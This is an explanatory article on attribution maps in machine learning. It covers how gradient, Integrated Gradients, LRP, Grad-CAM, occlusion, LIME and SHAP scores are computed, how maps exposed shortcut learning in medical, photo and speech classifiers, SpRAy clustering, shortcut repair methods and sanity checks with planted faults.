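# Attribution maps for finding model failures, and the bias of choosing models by how plausible their explanations look

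## Attribution maps and the two uses made of them

An attribution map gives each part of an input a score for how much that part contributed to a machine-learning model's output. The parts may be the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the columns of a table. Software usually draws the scores for an image as a heatmap, also called a saliency map, laid over the picture. Developers use attribution maps mainly to find faults in a model and to choose among models by keeping the one whose maps look sensible to someone who knows the subject.

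*Dual-Branch Fusion Transformer Networks for Remote Parkinson's Disease Screening via Hand-Drawn Graphics* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault found this way. The researchers trained neural networks to tell drawings by people with Parkinson's disease from drawings by healthy people, using circles, spirals and wave patterns from 66 participants. One network, which worked directly on the image, often labelled healthy people as ill and correctly classified only about 60% of the healthy spirals. The healthy drawings came on two kinds of paper, one smooth and one visibly fibrous. On the smooth sheets, the maps highlighted mostly blank paper. On the fibrous sheets, the network had misclassified every healthy drawing. It had apparently learned to treat a smooth background as a sign of health. Identifying texture as the likely cause required counting the errors for each type of paper,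 because the maps showed only that the background mattered.

In *MR_NET*, Catalano, Tibaldi and colleagues (2024) used attribution maps to choose between networks that sort images of breast tissue into benign, atypical and malignant. Their own design, MR_Net, classified 69% of 564 test images correctly, and a plain convolutional network classified 67%. Chance could easily produce that gap of about eleven images. To argue for MR_Net over the plain network, they relied on its heatmaps, which lay closer to the regions where pathologists find signs of disease. Two other networks, MobileNet and VGG-19, had reached 73%, but Catalano and colleagues rated them lower because their heatmaps covered large areas of tissue for no evident reason. Preferring sensible maps therefore meant accepting accuracy about four points lower on this test set. That choice may have had benefits, such as fewer errors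 on tissue from another hospital, but the experiment did not measure them.

Teams sometimes keep a model with an odd map. In *Automatic ovarian tumors recognition system based on ensemble convolutional neural network*, experts compared three networks' heatmaps on an ultrasound image. All three networks classified the tumour as benign, but one network's heatmap lay partly on the background and on printed text. The team kept all three networks and averaged their heatmaps. The average was closer to the experts' reading.

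### How the methods compute a score

A model gives one class the score $f(x)$ for an input $x$ with features $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a list of numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the prediction relative to a baseline input $x'$. The baseline represents the absence of the features; for images, it is often an all-black picture. This definition doesn't specify how to measure a contribution, and attribution methods differ in how they do it.

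The simplest choice is the gradient,

$$a_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the score changes when feature $i$ alone changes by a tiny amount. (Early saliency maps took its absolute value.) Gradient times input,

$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

scales that rate by the size of the feature, much as one multiplies a coefficient by a value to read a linear model. Both can fail where a function levels off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the only feature there is gets no credit for having moved the output from 0 to 1.

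Their own method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

Its scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In the levelling-off example, it gives the feature its full credit of 1.

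Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it back through the network. Each unit $j$ divides its relevance $r_j$ among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji} x_i}{\sum_k w_{jk} x_k + b_j} \, r_j.$$

Here $w_{ji}$ is the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$, and $b_j$ is a constant. In practice, a small term $\varepsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that this version of LRP reduces to gradient times input when all the network's nonlinear units are ReLUs, which output $\max(0, z)$.

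Grad-CAM, the method in all three medical cases above, works on the last convolutional layer of an image network. That layer produces a stack of coarse feature maps $A^k$, each a small grid of activations. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its average gradient over the $Z$ grid positions, adds the grids up and keeps the positive part:

$$M = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{uv}}.$$

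Software then stretches the coarse result over the image. A Grad-CAM map is blank whenever the weighted sum is zero or negative at every position, which can happen even when the network decides systematically. For one malignant image, VGG-19 gave the right class with 91.5% confidence and a completely blank heatmap. Catalano and colleagues concluded that the network had decided practically at random, but its decision may have been systematic.

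Occlusion needs no gradients. It sets a feature to zero, or covers a patch of the image with grey, and records the drop in the score:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i = 0).$$

The attribution map depends on the chosen patch size. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, the map concentrated on the main subject of a photograph only when the patches were large.

LIME perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model $g$, usually a linear one, to what $f$ outputs on the perturbed copies $z$:

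$$\min_g \sum_z \pi_x(z) \, \big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2.$$

The weight $\pi_x(z)$ favours copies close to $x$, a further penalty keeps $g$ simple, and the coefficients of $g$ are the attributions.

SHAP approximates Shapley values, which come from the theory of dividing a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. Imagine switching the features on one at a time. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the change in output when it comes on, averaged over all $n!$ possible orders:

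$$a_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big].$$

$S$ is the set of features already present, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only those are present. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, too many to compute the sum exactly. Computing $v(S)$ also requires choosing values for the absent features. These can come from a fixed baseline, from random examples, or from examples that match the features still present. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the last two give the same Shapley values only when the features are independent.

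### The same prediction under five methods

The function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ outputs 6 at the input $(2, 3)$ and 0 at the baseline $(0, 0)$.

The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which is 3, and with respect to $x_2$ it is $x_1$, which is 2. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives $2 \times 3 = 6$ and $3 \times 2 = 6$. Occlusion also gives 6 for each feature, because setting either one to zero reduces the product from 6 to 0. Integrated Gradients uses the straight path through the points $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$, so the first score is $2 \int_0^1 3\alpha \, d\alpha = 3$ and the second is $3 \int_0^1 2\alpha \, d\alpha = 3$. Shapley values average each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. The first feature added contributes 0, since the other is still zero, and the second contributes 6, so each feature averages 3.

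| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Occlusion | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Shapley values | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Every row is computed correctly, and each has a use. Someone who wants to raise the output with a small change should use the gradient and nudge $x_1$. Someone who wants to know the effect of removing a feature should use occlusion, which shows that removing either one loses the entire output. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values suit someone who wants to divide the output of 6 into shares. Gradient times input is harder to defend here except as a linear approximation, and its scores add up to twice the output.

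Ancona and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with two investments. Suppose the capital after ten years is $1.05 x_1 + 10 x_2$, with \$100,000 in the first investment and \$1,000 in the second. The gradient is $(1.05, 10)$, so an extra dollar adds more to the final capital if it goes into the second investment. But the first investment contributes \$105,000 of the final \$115,000, and the second contributes \$10,000. In this example, a developer who mistook one kind of map for the other would rank the two inputs in the wrong order.

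They also considered the requirement that the scores of any group of features add up to the drop in output when the whole group is set to zero. They proved that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LRP and occlusion all meet this requirement for groups of every size only where the model behaves linearly, and there they all give the same scores. In the product, each feature alone would have to score 6 and the two scores would also have to add up to 6, which is impossible because one number per feature cannot represent the interaction between them.

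LIME's coefficients for the product depend on how the inputs are perturbed and how the samples are weighted. If the perturbations are tiny changes around $(2, 3)$, the coefficients approach the gradient, $(3, 2)$. If the perturbations switch the features on and off and the four combinations count equally, the coefficients are $(3, 3)$. They move to $(6, 6)$ as the weight on the combination with both features off approaches zero. LRP needs a network because its rule divides up sums, and Grad-CAM needs convolutional layers.

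The attributions also depend on the baseline. Changing it from zero to $(1, 1)$ changes both Integrated Gradients and Shapley values from $(3, 3)$ to $(2, 3)$, so $x_2$ gets more credit than $x_1$ instead of an equal share. The two methods can also disagree. For the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, at $(1, 3)$ with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values give half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, call a preference between those results "somewhat subjective". They also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method in its family that treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offer four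 sets of axioms under which the method is unique within a class.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Each method makes a choice about one or more of five things: what a feature's absence means, the reference input, the path from reference to input, the range of perturbations, and the rule for passing a quantity back through the network. Methods also disagree widely in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some methods produce maps that do not depend on the model at all, so we cannot assume that every method is sound for some purpose.

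### Shortcuts, plausibility and faithfulness

A shortcut, or spurious signal, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task, so a model that relies on it fails elsewhere. Smooth paper was one example, and *Generative Data Augmentation for ArUco-Free RGB-Based 6-DoF Object Pose Estimation* describes another, in a network that estimates the position and orientation of objects from photographs. The network's saliency maps showed that it relied on the printed markers around the objects. When the team retrained it on images without markers, the highlighted area shifted partly to the board and the background, which suggests that a model can turn to a new shortcut when one is removed.

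Ordinary testing tends to miss shortcuts because the test data usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same shortcuts. This is the main reason for looking at attribution maps. Good test performance that relies on a shortcut is called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that read its questioner's posture instead of doing arithmetic. For example, one image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag on the photographs.

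A map is useful for that purpose only if it reflects what the model computes, and a viewer cannot check this by eye. Most later work uses the distinction Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew between plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", as quoted in *Rethinking AI Explainability and Plausibility* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the model's decision process.

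People measure plausibility by comparing the map with a region an expert has outlined, or by asking experts to rate it. In *PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 paper on a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians rated 100 heatmaps of correctly classified images an average of 4.39 out of 5. Neither method examines the network, so clinicians could give the same average to heatmaps painted by hand. The outline method can also penalize a map for highlighting relevant evidence outside the expert's region. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, where their map also highlighted the leaf underneath. The leaf may be fair evidence for a butterfly, but a score based on a box around the insect would count it as an error.

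Measuring faithfulness requires an intervention, such as deleting the pixels with the highest scores and measuring how far the output falls. But the output may fall because an image with deleted pixels is unlike anything in the training data.

An implausible map therefore has two possible causes. The model may be doing something strange, which a developer would want to discover, or the method may have misrepresented a sound model. Likewise, a plausible map may come from a sound model or from a method that hides a model's faults. If developers pick their attribution method because its maps look right, they will favour methods that make faulty models look sound. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) advises model developers to care less about plausibility for this reason, since the model they want to understand need not agree with human intuition. Jin and colleagues go further,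 arguing that optimising explanations for plausibility is sometimes harmful and never helps people to understand or rightly trust a model. They would use plausibility only as a proxy for how people will interpret an explanation. These objections seem right for choosing a method, but they do not settle whether plausibility is a good way to choose a model once the method is known to be faithful.

### Models that perform alike and differ inside

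Choosing between models by their maps makes sense only if several models perform about equally well. Statisticians call the collection of such models the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four people give different accounts of one crime. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, write it as

$$R(F, f^*, \varepsilon) = \{ f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon \},$$

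where $F$ is the class of models under consideration, $L$ the loss (a measure of error), $f^*$ the best model and $\varepsilon$ the tolerance. Both $L$ and $\varepsilon$ are up to the analyst. If $L$ is the error rate, MR_Net belongs to the set in the breast-tissue study only with a tolerance of at least four percentage points. On the loss that Catalano and colleagues report alongside accuracy, MR_Net had the lowest value of the networks they compared and would itself be $f^*$.

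A small example shows why members of the set can have different maps. Suppose two columns of a table are identical in every row. A model that uses only the first column and a model that uses only the second make the same predictions and have the same loss, but a faithful map gives all the credit to the first column for one model and to the second for the other. The data cannot favour either model, so an analyst who keeps the one with the more sensible map is relying on prior beliefs. In real data the columns are only correlated, and the effect is weaker. Poiret and colleagues found on five public datasets that explanations from well-performing models varied greatly below 128 training examples and became more similar as the sample grew. But more data does not remove every difference. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports, from 93,510 comparisons, that explanations differ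 persistently between kinds of model, such as decision trees and linear models, even when the models learned from the same split of the data. It concludes that anyone who selects a model also selects an explanation. Doing so deliberately to support a desired conclusion is called X-hacking.

### Three claims a map may have to support

People draw three kinds of conclusions from attribution maps. The first is about what the model uses, for example that a network relies on the background. The second is about generalisation, meaning performance on data outside the training set, for example that the network will fail in a clinic that uses different paper. The third is about the world, for example that a patch of tissue or a column of a table is related to the disease.

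A faithful map is direct but partial evidence of what the model uses. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) objects that a saliency map shows which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. The map explaining why a picture might show a Siberian husky can be nearly identical to the map explaining why the same picture might show a flute. Similarly, a heatmap centred on a tumour is equally consistent with a network that has learned the shape of cells and one that has learned the shade of the stain.

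Testing whether a model generalises requires data from another source. In the Parkinson's study, Lin and colleagues used a map to find the paper problem, then added a second branch that works on the frequencies in the image, which they expected to be less sensitive to background texture. It was less sensitive on the original data. But when they sent drawings through the messaging app LINE, whose image compression altered the frequencies, the share of healthy people whom the frequency-based classifier correctly cleared fell from 86.40% to 45.53%. The added branch had introduced a new dependence on how the images were made.

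Claims about the world need the most support. A model that forecasts storms from a barometer reading does use the barometer, and it may work in every country, but moving the needle by hand will not cause a storm. Sarpong and Commey note that most attribution methods compute associations relative to some reference distribution, and that the results become causal only under assumptions that authors rarely state. *A multimodal deep learning model for predicting impending rupture*, on abdominal aortic aneurysms, had two radiologists judge whether heatmaps fell on anatomically reasonable places. It presents this as a check of face validity that does not establish what causes the disease. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that clinicians may otherwise infer a mechanism where there is none, especially when a map agrees with their intuition.

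Cases from working models can show that maps have led people to real faults, but they can't provide a success rate, because nobody counts the faults that maps failed to reveal. To measure one, researchers plant a fault so that they know the right diagnosis in advance. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird in a training set onto sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network then classified backgrounds with no animal in them with 97% accuracy, so a faithful map had to highlight the background. With such a test, researchers can measure both misses and false alarms (maps that indicate reliance on a feature the model does not rely on), but only for the kinds of fault they thought to plant.

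Theory covers all models of a given form, as the product example does on a very small scale, but it doesn't show how often the awkward cases occur. Trials with people test whether having the maps helps a person make better decisions, which faithful maps don't guarantee. In the same 2020 study, 54 participants played the role of quality testers and rated whether a company should sell a dog-breed classifier.

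Testing the claim about generalisation requires scoring many models for plausibility, testing each on data from a new source, and checking whether plausibility correlates with performance on that data. Automated searches, which look for a model with a chosen explanation while holding accuracy nearly fixed, bear mostly on claims about the world. A successful search proves that the data allowed the chosen explanation, along with any others the search could have found, but it cannot show how often analysts look for a model with a chosen explanation.

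## Faults found in working models

The best-known fault that attribution maps have exposed was in a classifier of everyday photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, computed LRP maps for a model that recognised horses with good test accuracy. On many horse pictures, the relevance was in a bottom corner, on the copyright tag of a photographer's archive. About one in five horse pictures in the dataset had such a tag. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier stopped recognising the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

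In this case the map made the discovery. The edits then supplied evidence that doesn't depend on the map, which matters because a watermark experiment from 2026 has challenged the horse case. (The other famous example, a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow, was a model that researchers had trained badly on purpose.)

### How SpRAy sorts the maps of a whole dataset

A developer who looks at maps one at a time can easily miss a shortcut that only some images contain. If a fifth of the horse pictures carry the tag, a random sample of five will include no tagged pictures about a third of the time. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore devised Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups the maps of many images so that a person can examine one group at a time. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026)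 explains how it works.

The developer first computes a map for every image, giving $h_1, \dots, h_n$. Lapuschkin and colleagues shrank each map by adding up the relevance within small patches, which makes the comparison less sensitive to exact positions. The software then scores how similar each pair of maps is, for example with

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|h_i - h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

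This similarity score equals 1 for identical maps and falls towards 0 as they diverge, at a rate set by $\sigma$. The software keeps the scores between each map and its nearest neighbours and sets the others to zero. This produces a network in which every map is a point and similar maps have strong links.

The next step looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. Let $S$ be the table of similarities and $D$ the diagonal matrix that holds each map's total similarity to the others. The software computes

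$$L = I - D^{-1}S$$

and finds the eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues. A tiny example shows why this helps. Suppose maps 1 and 2 are identical, maps 3 and 4 are identical, and no link joins the two pairs. Then $L$ has exactly two eigenvalues equal to zero, with eigenvectors $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. Reading across the two vectors gives each map a pair of coordinates: $(1,0)$ for maps 1 and 2, and $(0,1)$ for maps 3 and 4. Real maps never separate so cleanly, but a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump still suggest how many groups there are.

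Finally, a standard clustering algorithm groups the maps by their new coordinates, and a person looks at each group to work out what its maps have in common. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders and colleagues (2019) also used t-SNE or UMAP to plot the many-dimensional coordinates in two dimensions, so that the person could see the groups.

Delzer and Bender illustrate the result with handwritten digits. They coloured half of the zeros red and left the remaining digits white. SpRAy split the zeros into two clear clusters, one where the network relied on colour and one where it relied on shape. Clustering the maps can also reveal more than clustering the images. On recordings of two Atari games, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that SpRAy isolated phases of play they had earlier picked out by hand, and that these phases were less clear in the raw game screens.

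Harder cases need much more human work. Delzer and Bender applied SpRAy to image classifiers whose shortcuts they already knew. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so they tried many settings, inspected the plots and drew the boundaries by hand. On tissue images where the known shortcut was a colour cast, the plots separated a few images with a black bar across them. On portraits where the known shortcut was gender, the plots often grouped people by background colour. These may have been real shortcuts that had arisen by chance in small samples, but Delzer and Bender had no labels to check this. They doubt that someone who did not know the shortcut in advance could have found the same groups. Maps that were easy to read did not always cluster well, and worse-looking maps sometimes clustered very well.

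### Chest X-rays, unsupervised models and speech

Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from several hospital systems. The networks used marks specific to each hospital, which helped because pneumonia was much more common in some hospitals' images than in others'. The main evidence was that performance often fell on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data, and that a network trained to name the hospital did so almost perfectly. Heatmaps then pointed to one source of information about the hospital, the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the picture.

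DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) studied networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They too had reason to suspect a fault before they looked at a map, because the positive and negative training images often came from different sources and the networks did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The maps highlighted text markers and image edges as well as the lungs. The researchers then edited some of the highlighted features to see whether the output changed.

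Developers can sometimes run a decisive test without an attribution map. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, describe an experiment in which Haynes and colleagues covered the lungs in chest X-rays. Some COVID-19 classifiers performed as well as before, so they can't have needed the lungs. Developers can run this test without guessing what the shortcut is, as long as they know where the legitimate evidence lies.

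*Explainable AI Reveals Clever Hans Effects in Unsupervised Learning Models* (Kauffmann and colleagues, 2025) examined models that learn without labels to detect unusual images, such as photographs of defective products. According to *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, 2026), the researchers attributed the output to frequencies in the image instead of pixels. The resulting maps revealed that the model was sensitive to antialiasing, a smoothing step that software may apply when it shrinks a picture. Changing how the software shrank the pictures confirmed this, because detection got worse although the products were the same. The maps revealed the fault only after the researchers had chosen features in which it could show up. A heatmap over pixels is poorly suited to showing a fine pattern spread across the whole picture.

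Liu and colleagues detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts of speech recordings in one widely used collection. Because of this result, Jouaiti and Ma looked for similar problems in five other collections. They trained the same kind of classifier on full recordings, on the first second alone and on the stretches without speech. They scored each with a weighted F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect classification.

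The clearest result came from TORGO, a collection of recordings from seven speakers with dysarthria (impaired speech caused by poor muscle control) and eight without. With a standard set of 88 acoustic features, the classifier scored 0.90 on silence and 0.82 on full recordings. In UCLASS, which contains only people who stutter, Jouaiti and Ma used silence alone to predict where each recording was made, and scored 0.89.

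Jouaiti and Ma computed Shapley values only afterwards, and only for TORGO. The most important features were related to loudness, which depends partly on the microphone and its distance from the speaker, so loudness looked like the shortcut. But when they equalised the loudness of the recordings, the classifier still scored 0.92 on silence, and other features of the voice now had the highest Shapley values. The first explanation may have been right about the original classifier, but equalising loudness did not remove the problem.

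The evidence is weaker for some of the other collections. In MDVR-KCL, a set of Parkinson's recordings, silence gave scores of 0.46 to 0.59 before noise reduction, against 0.74 to 0.87 for full recordings. For depression, silence gave 0.66 to 0.74, but about a quarter of the participants were depressed, and always answering "not depressed" would score about 0.66 on a test set with that mix. Even the TORGO result rests on very few people. A fifth of 15 speakers is three, so the gap between 0.82 and 0.90 means little. Silence can also contain breathing, which dysarthria affects. Jouaiti and Ma acknowledge that they did not identify where the information in the silent parts came from.

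### Testing what a map suggests

These cases point to a sound order of work. A map, or a group of maps, suggests that the model relies on some feature. The developer edits or removes that feature while leaving the rest of the input alone, and measures the change in output,

$$f(x) - f(\tilde{x}),$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the edited input. One image is not enough, so the developer averages the change over many. The last step, which checks generalisation, is to test the model on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

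It helps to test both removing and adding the suspected feature. In the horse case, removing the tag showed that the classifier needed it for those pictures, and adding it to a picture of a car showed that the tag could be enough by itself. A control, such as covering an equally large area elsewhere in the picture, is also useful because the edit itself may affect the model's output.

Schnake and colleagues added watermarks to every handwritten six in a training set. They then removed the pixels that LRP associated with the watermark and trained new networks on the cleaned images. The removal left grey shading and sharp edges, and the new networks still relied partly on the watermark. Traces of an edit can become a shortcut if they appear in only one class. The researchers' own method describes each image as a sum of small strokes and removes the strokes that overlap with the watermark. Networks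 retrained on those images came within 0.7 percentage points of networks trained on images without watermarks. But the researchers had told the software where each watermark was, so the experiment did not test whether the method could help find an unknown one.

Researchers often stop once they have a map and a hypothesis. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed 90 papers on reinforcement learning, in which software agents learn from rewards how to act, often in video games. Eleven of the papers used saliency maps as evidence, and together they made 46 claims. Forty of the claims explained the agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 were backed by a further experiment, and one of those experiments only collected more maps from other runs of the game. Researchers had changed the input and observed the response for the other two. The survey covers one field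 up to 2019, so it does not give a current rate for fields such as medical imaging.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses themselves, using versions of Atari games they could modify. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Agents sometimes open a tunnel through the wall, and the maps highlight it, so people had concluded that the agents aim at tunnels. If so, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when it moves. But the highlighting faded when the researchers shifted the bricks left and grew stronger when they shifted them right. This undermines the map as evidence that the agent aims at tunnels, but it doesn't prove that the agent never aimed at them, because the researchers measured the highlighting, not where the agent sent the ball.

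In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps kept highlighting the displayed score, so the second hypothesis was that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues tested this by resetting the score at intervals, replacing it with random values, fixing it or making it count down. The agent did worse when the score jumped around, so the maps correctly indicated that the score mattered. But the highlighting stayed almost the same under every change. Correlations between the change in highlighting and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, so the maps gave little indication of which changes would harm the agent's performance.

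The last hypothesis was that the maps of the same game highlighted enemies more as they approached the player, as they seemed to when watched. This pattern was mostly absent when measured. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its highlighting ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or farther away, the correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.04. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but can't explain behaviour without other evidence.

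### Repairing a model after finding the fault

The simplest repair is to collect data without the shortcut and retrain. Delzer and Bender compared five methods for cases where a developer can't do that. They used five image datasets:

- In Squares, the task was to judge the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut was the brightness of the background.
- In one set of celebrity portraits, the task was to recognise smiles, and the shortcut was the opacity of a watermark.
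- In another set of portraits, the task was to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut was gender.
- In Camelyon17, the task was to detect breast cancer that had spread, and the shortcut was the colour cast of two hospitals' images.
- In Follicles, the task was to judge the stage of development of ovarian follicles, and the shortcut was their size.

All but Follicles came in two versions, which makes nine tests. Those versions had 800 training images, with only eight in a group that went against the shortcut.

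The main danger is a model that does well on average but fails on rare images. To detect this, testers divide the images by label and shortcut into four groups (smiling or not, with a faint or bold watermark) and report the lowest accuracy among them, called worst-group accuracy. On one version of Squares, the unrepaired classifier got 97.5% of the validation images right, but its worst-group accuracy on the test images was 1.8%.

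Two of the methods use no explanations. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the network's last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to groups where it has done badly.

The two ClArC methods start from the network's internal activations $a$. They compare images with and without the shortcut to find a direction $v$ that represents it. P-ClArC then replaces each activation with

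$$a' = a - v v^\top (a - z),$$

where $v$ has length 1 and $z$ is the average activation of images without the shortcut. Every image ends up at the same position along $v$, so the later layers can no longer tell from that direction whether the shortcut is present. If $v$ also captures part of the legitimate evidence, the network loses that too. RR-ClArC instead retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity along $v$, a relative of the methods that penalise attributions during training.

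The fifth method is Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) extended in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. Software alters an image just enough to change the model's prediction. A teacher, who may be a human expert, then judges whether the altered image belongs to the new class. If the model now predicts "smiling" because a watermark has become bolder, the teacher keeps the label "not smiling", and the image goes into the training set. Bender and colleagues argue that this can expose faults that attribution maps may miss, such as sensitivity to an object's scale, the colour profile or the absence of a feature.

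The percentages below are averages of Delzer and Bender's worst-group accuracies. The last two columns cover the five tests for which SpRAy produced usable labels for the shortcut.

| Method | Needs shortcut labels | All nine tests, true labels | Five tests, true labels | Five tests, SpRAy labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No repair | No | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| DFR | Yes | 36 | 44 | 39 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 48 | 51 | 49 |
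| P-ClArC | Yes | 48 | 52 | 41 |
| RR-ClArC | Yes | 61 | 58 | 48 |
| CFKD | No | 63 | 64 | 64 |

All five methods helped on average, but none was reliable. CFKD had the highest worst-group accuracy in four of the nine tests, but on one version of the cancer images it lowered that accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

Four of the methods require someone to label which images contain the shortcut. The last column of the table makes SpRAy's labels look better than they were, because it leaves out the four tests where SpRAy failed. Its labels were nearly perfect on Squares, but on the smiling portraits it placed 30 unsmiling faces in the group with a bold watermark, including only six of the ten that belonged there. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy there fell from 32.6% to 12.6%. On the follicles it fell from 66.7% to 45.8%, slightly worse than with no repair.

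Choosing among repaired models was also difficult. In most tests, the validation data had only two images from each rare group, so the measured accuracy for each of these groups could only be 0, 50 or 100%. A developer who tries many settings will probably find one that gets both images right by luck. On one version of the blond-hair portraits, a developer relying on the validation images would have applied P-ClArC at the network's first layer, although the sixth was best on the test images.

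CFKD's lead calls for some caution. Delzer and Bender both worked on the 2025 paper about CFKD. Their teacher was a second network trained on data without the shortcut, which gave CFKD information that the other methods did not have. A human expert might do as well, but the comparison did not test this. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images that the network had usually learned to classify perfectly. DFR's inventors recommend setting aside fresh images.

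### What the published cases leave out

These cases don't show how reliably attribution maps find faults, because failed searches and false alarms don't make good papers and mostly go unreported. Even a hundred published discoveries could come from a method that finds most faults or one that finds very few.

The published cases probably also favour faults that are easy to spot in a map. A copyright tag or a metal marker occupies a small area, and a person can recognise it at once. If a model relies on the overall colour of an image, its map may cover the whole picture without indicating any particular fault.

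Delzer and Bender's study is unusual in reporting failed searches. They obtained usable groups from SpRAy in five of nine tests, even though they knew the shortcut each time and could keep adjusting the settings to find it. A developer auditing an unfamiliar model would not know when to stop adjusting them.

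## Tests with faults planted on purpose

Nobody knows in advance what a working model has learned, so there is no known correct answer to check its attribution maps against. Planting a fault in the training data largely solves this problem. If a researcher prints a hospital's tag on every X-ray of one class and on no others, the network will probably learn the tag, and the researcher knows which pixels a faithful map should highlight.

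The researcher still has to check that the network learned the fault. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) outlines a procedure for classifiers that may recognise one object by another that often appears beside it. Researchers first create some datasets with that correlation and some without. They then use controlled images to verify which models learned it, and only afterwards score how strongly each explanation highlights the wrong object. Even then, they don't know everything the network uses. A network that has learned the tag may also use the bones, in which case a map that highlights both would be correct, but a researcher who expects only the tag would give it a lower score.

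### Networks with random weights

The crudest way to plant a fault is to destroy what a network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back to the first. At each step, they computed new maps for the same pictures. If a method's maps stay the same throughout, they cannot depend on what the network learned. For a linear model $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so the gradient map changes with the weights, as it should.

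They ran this check on a large classifier of everyday photographs and on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when layers were randomized. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU on the backward pass. Its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were random, and so did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map.

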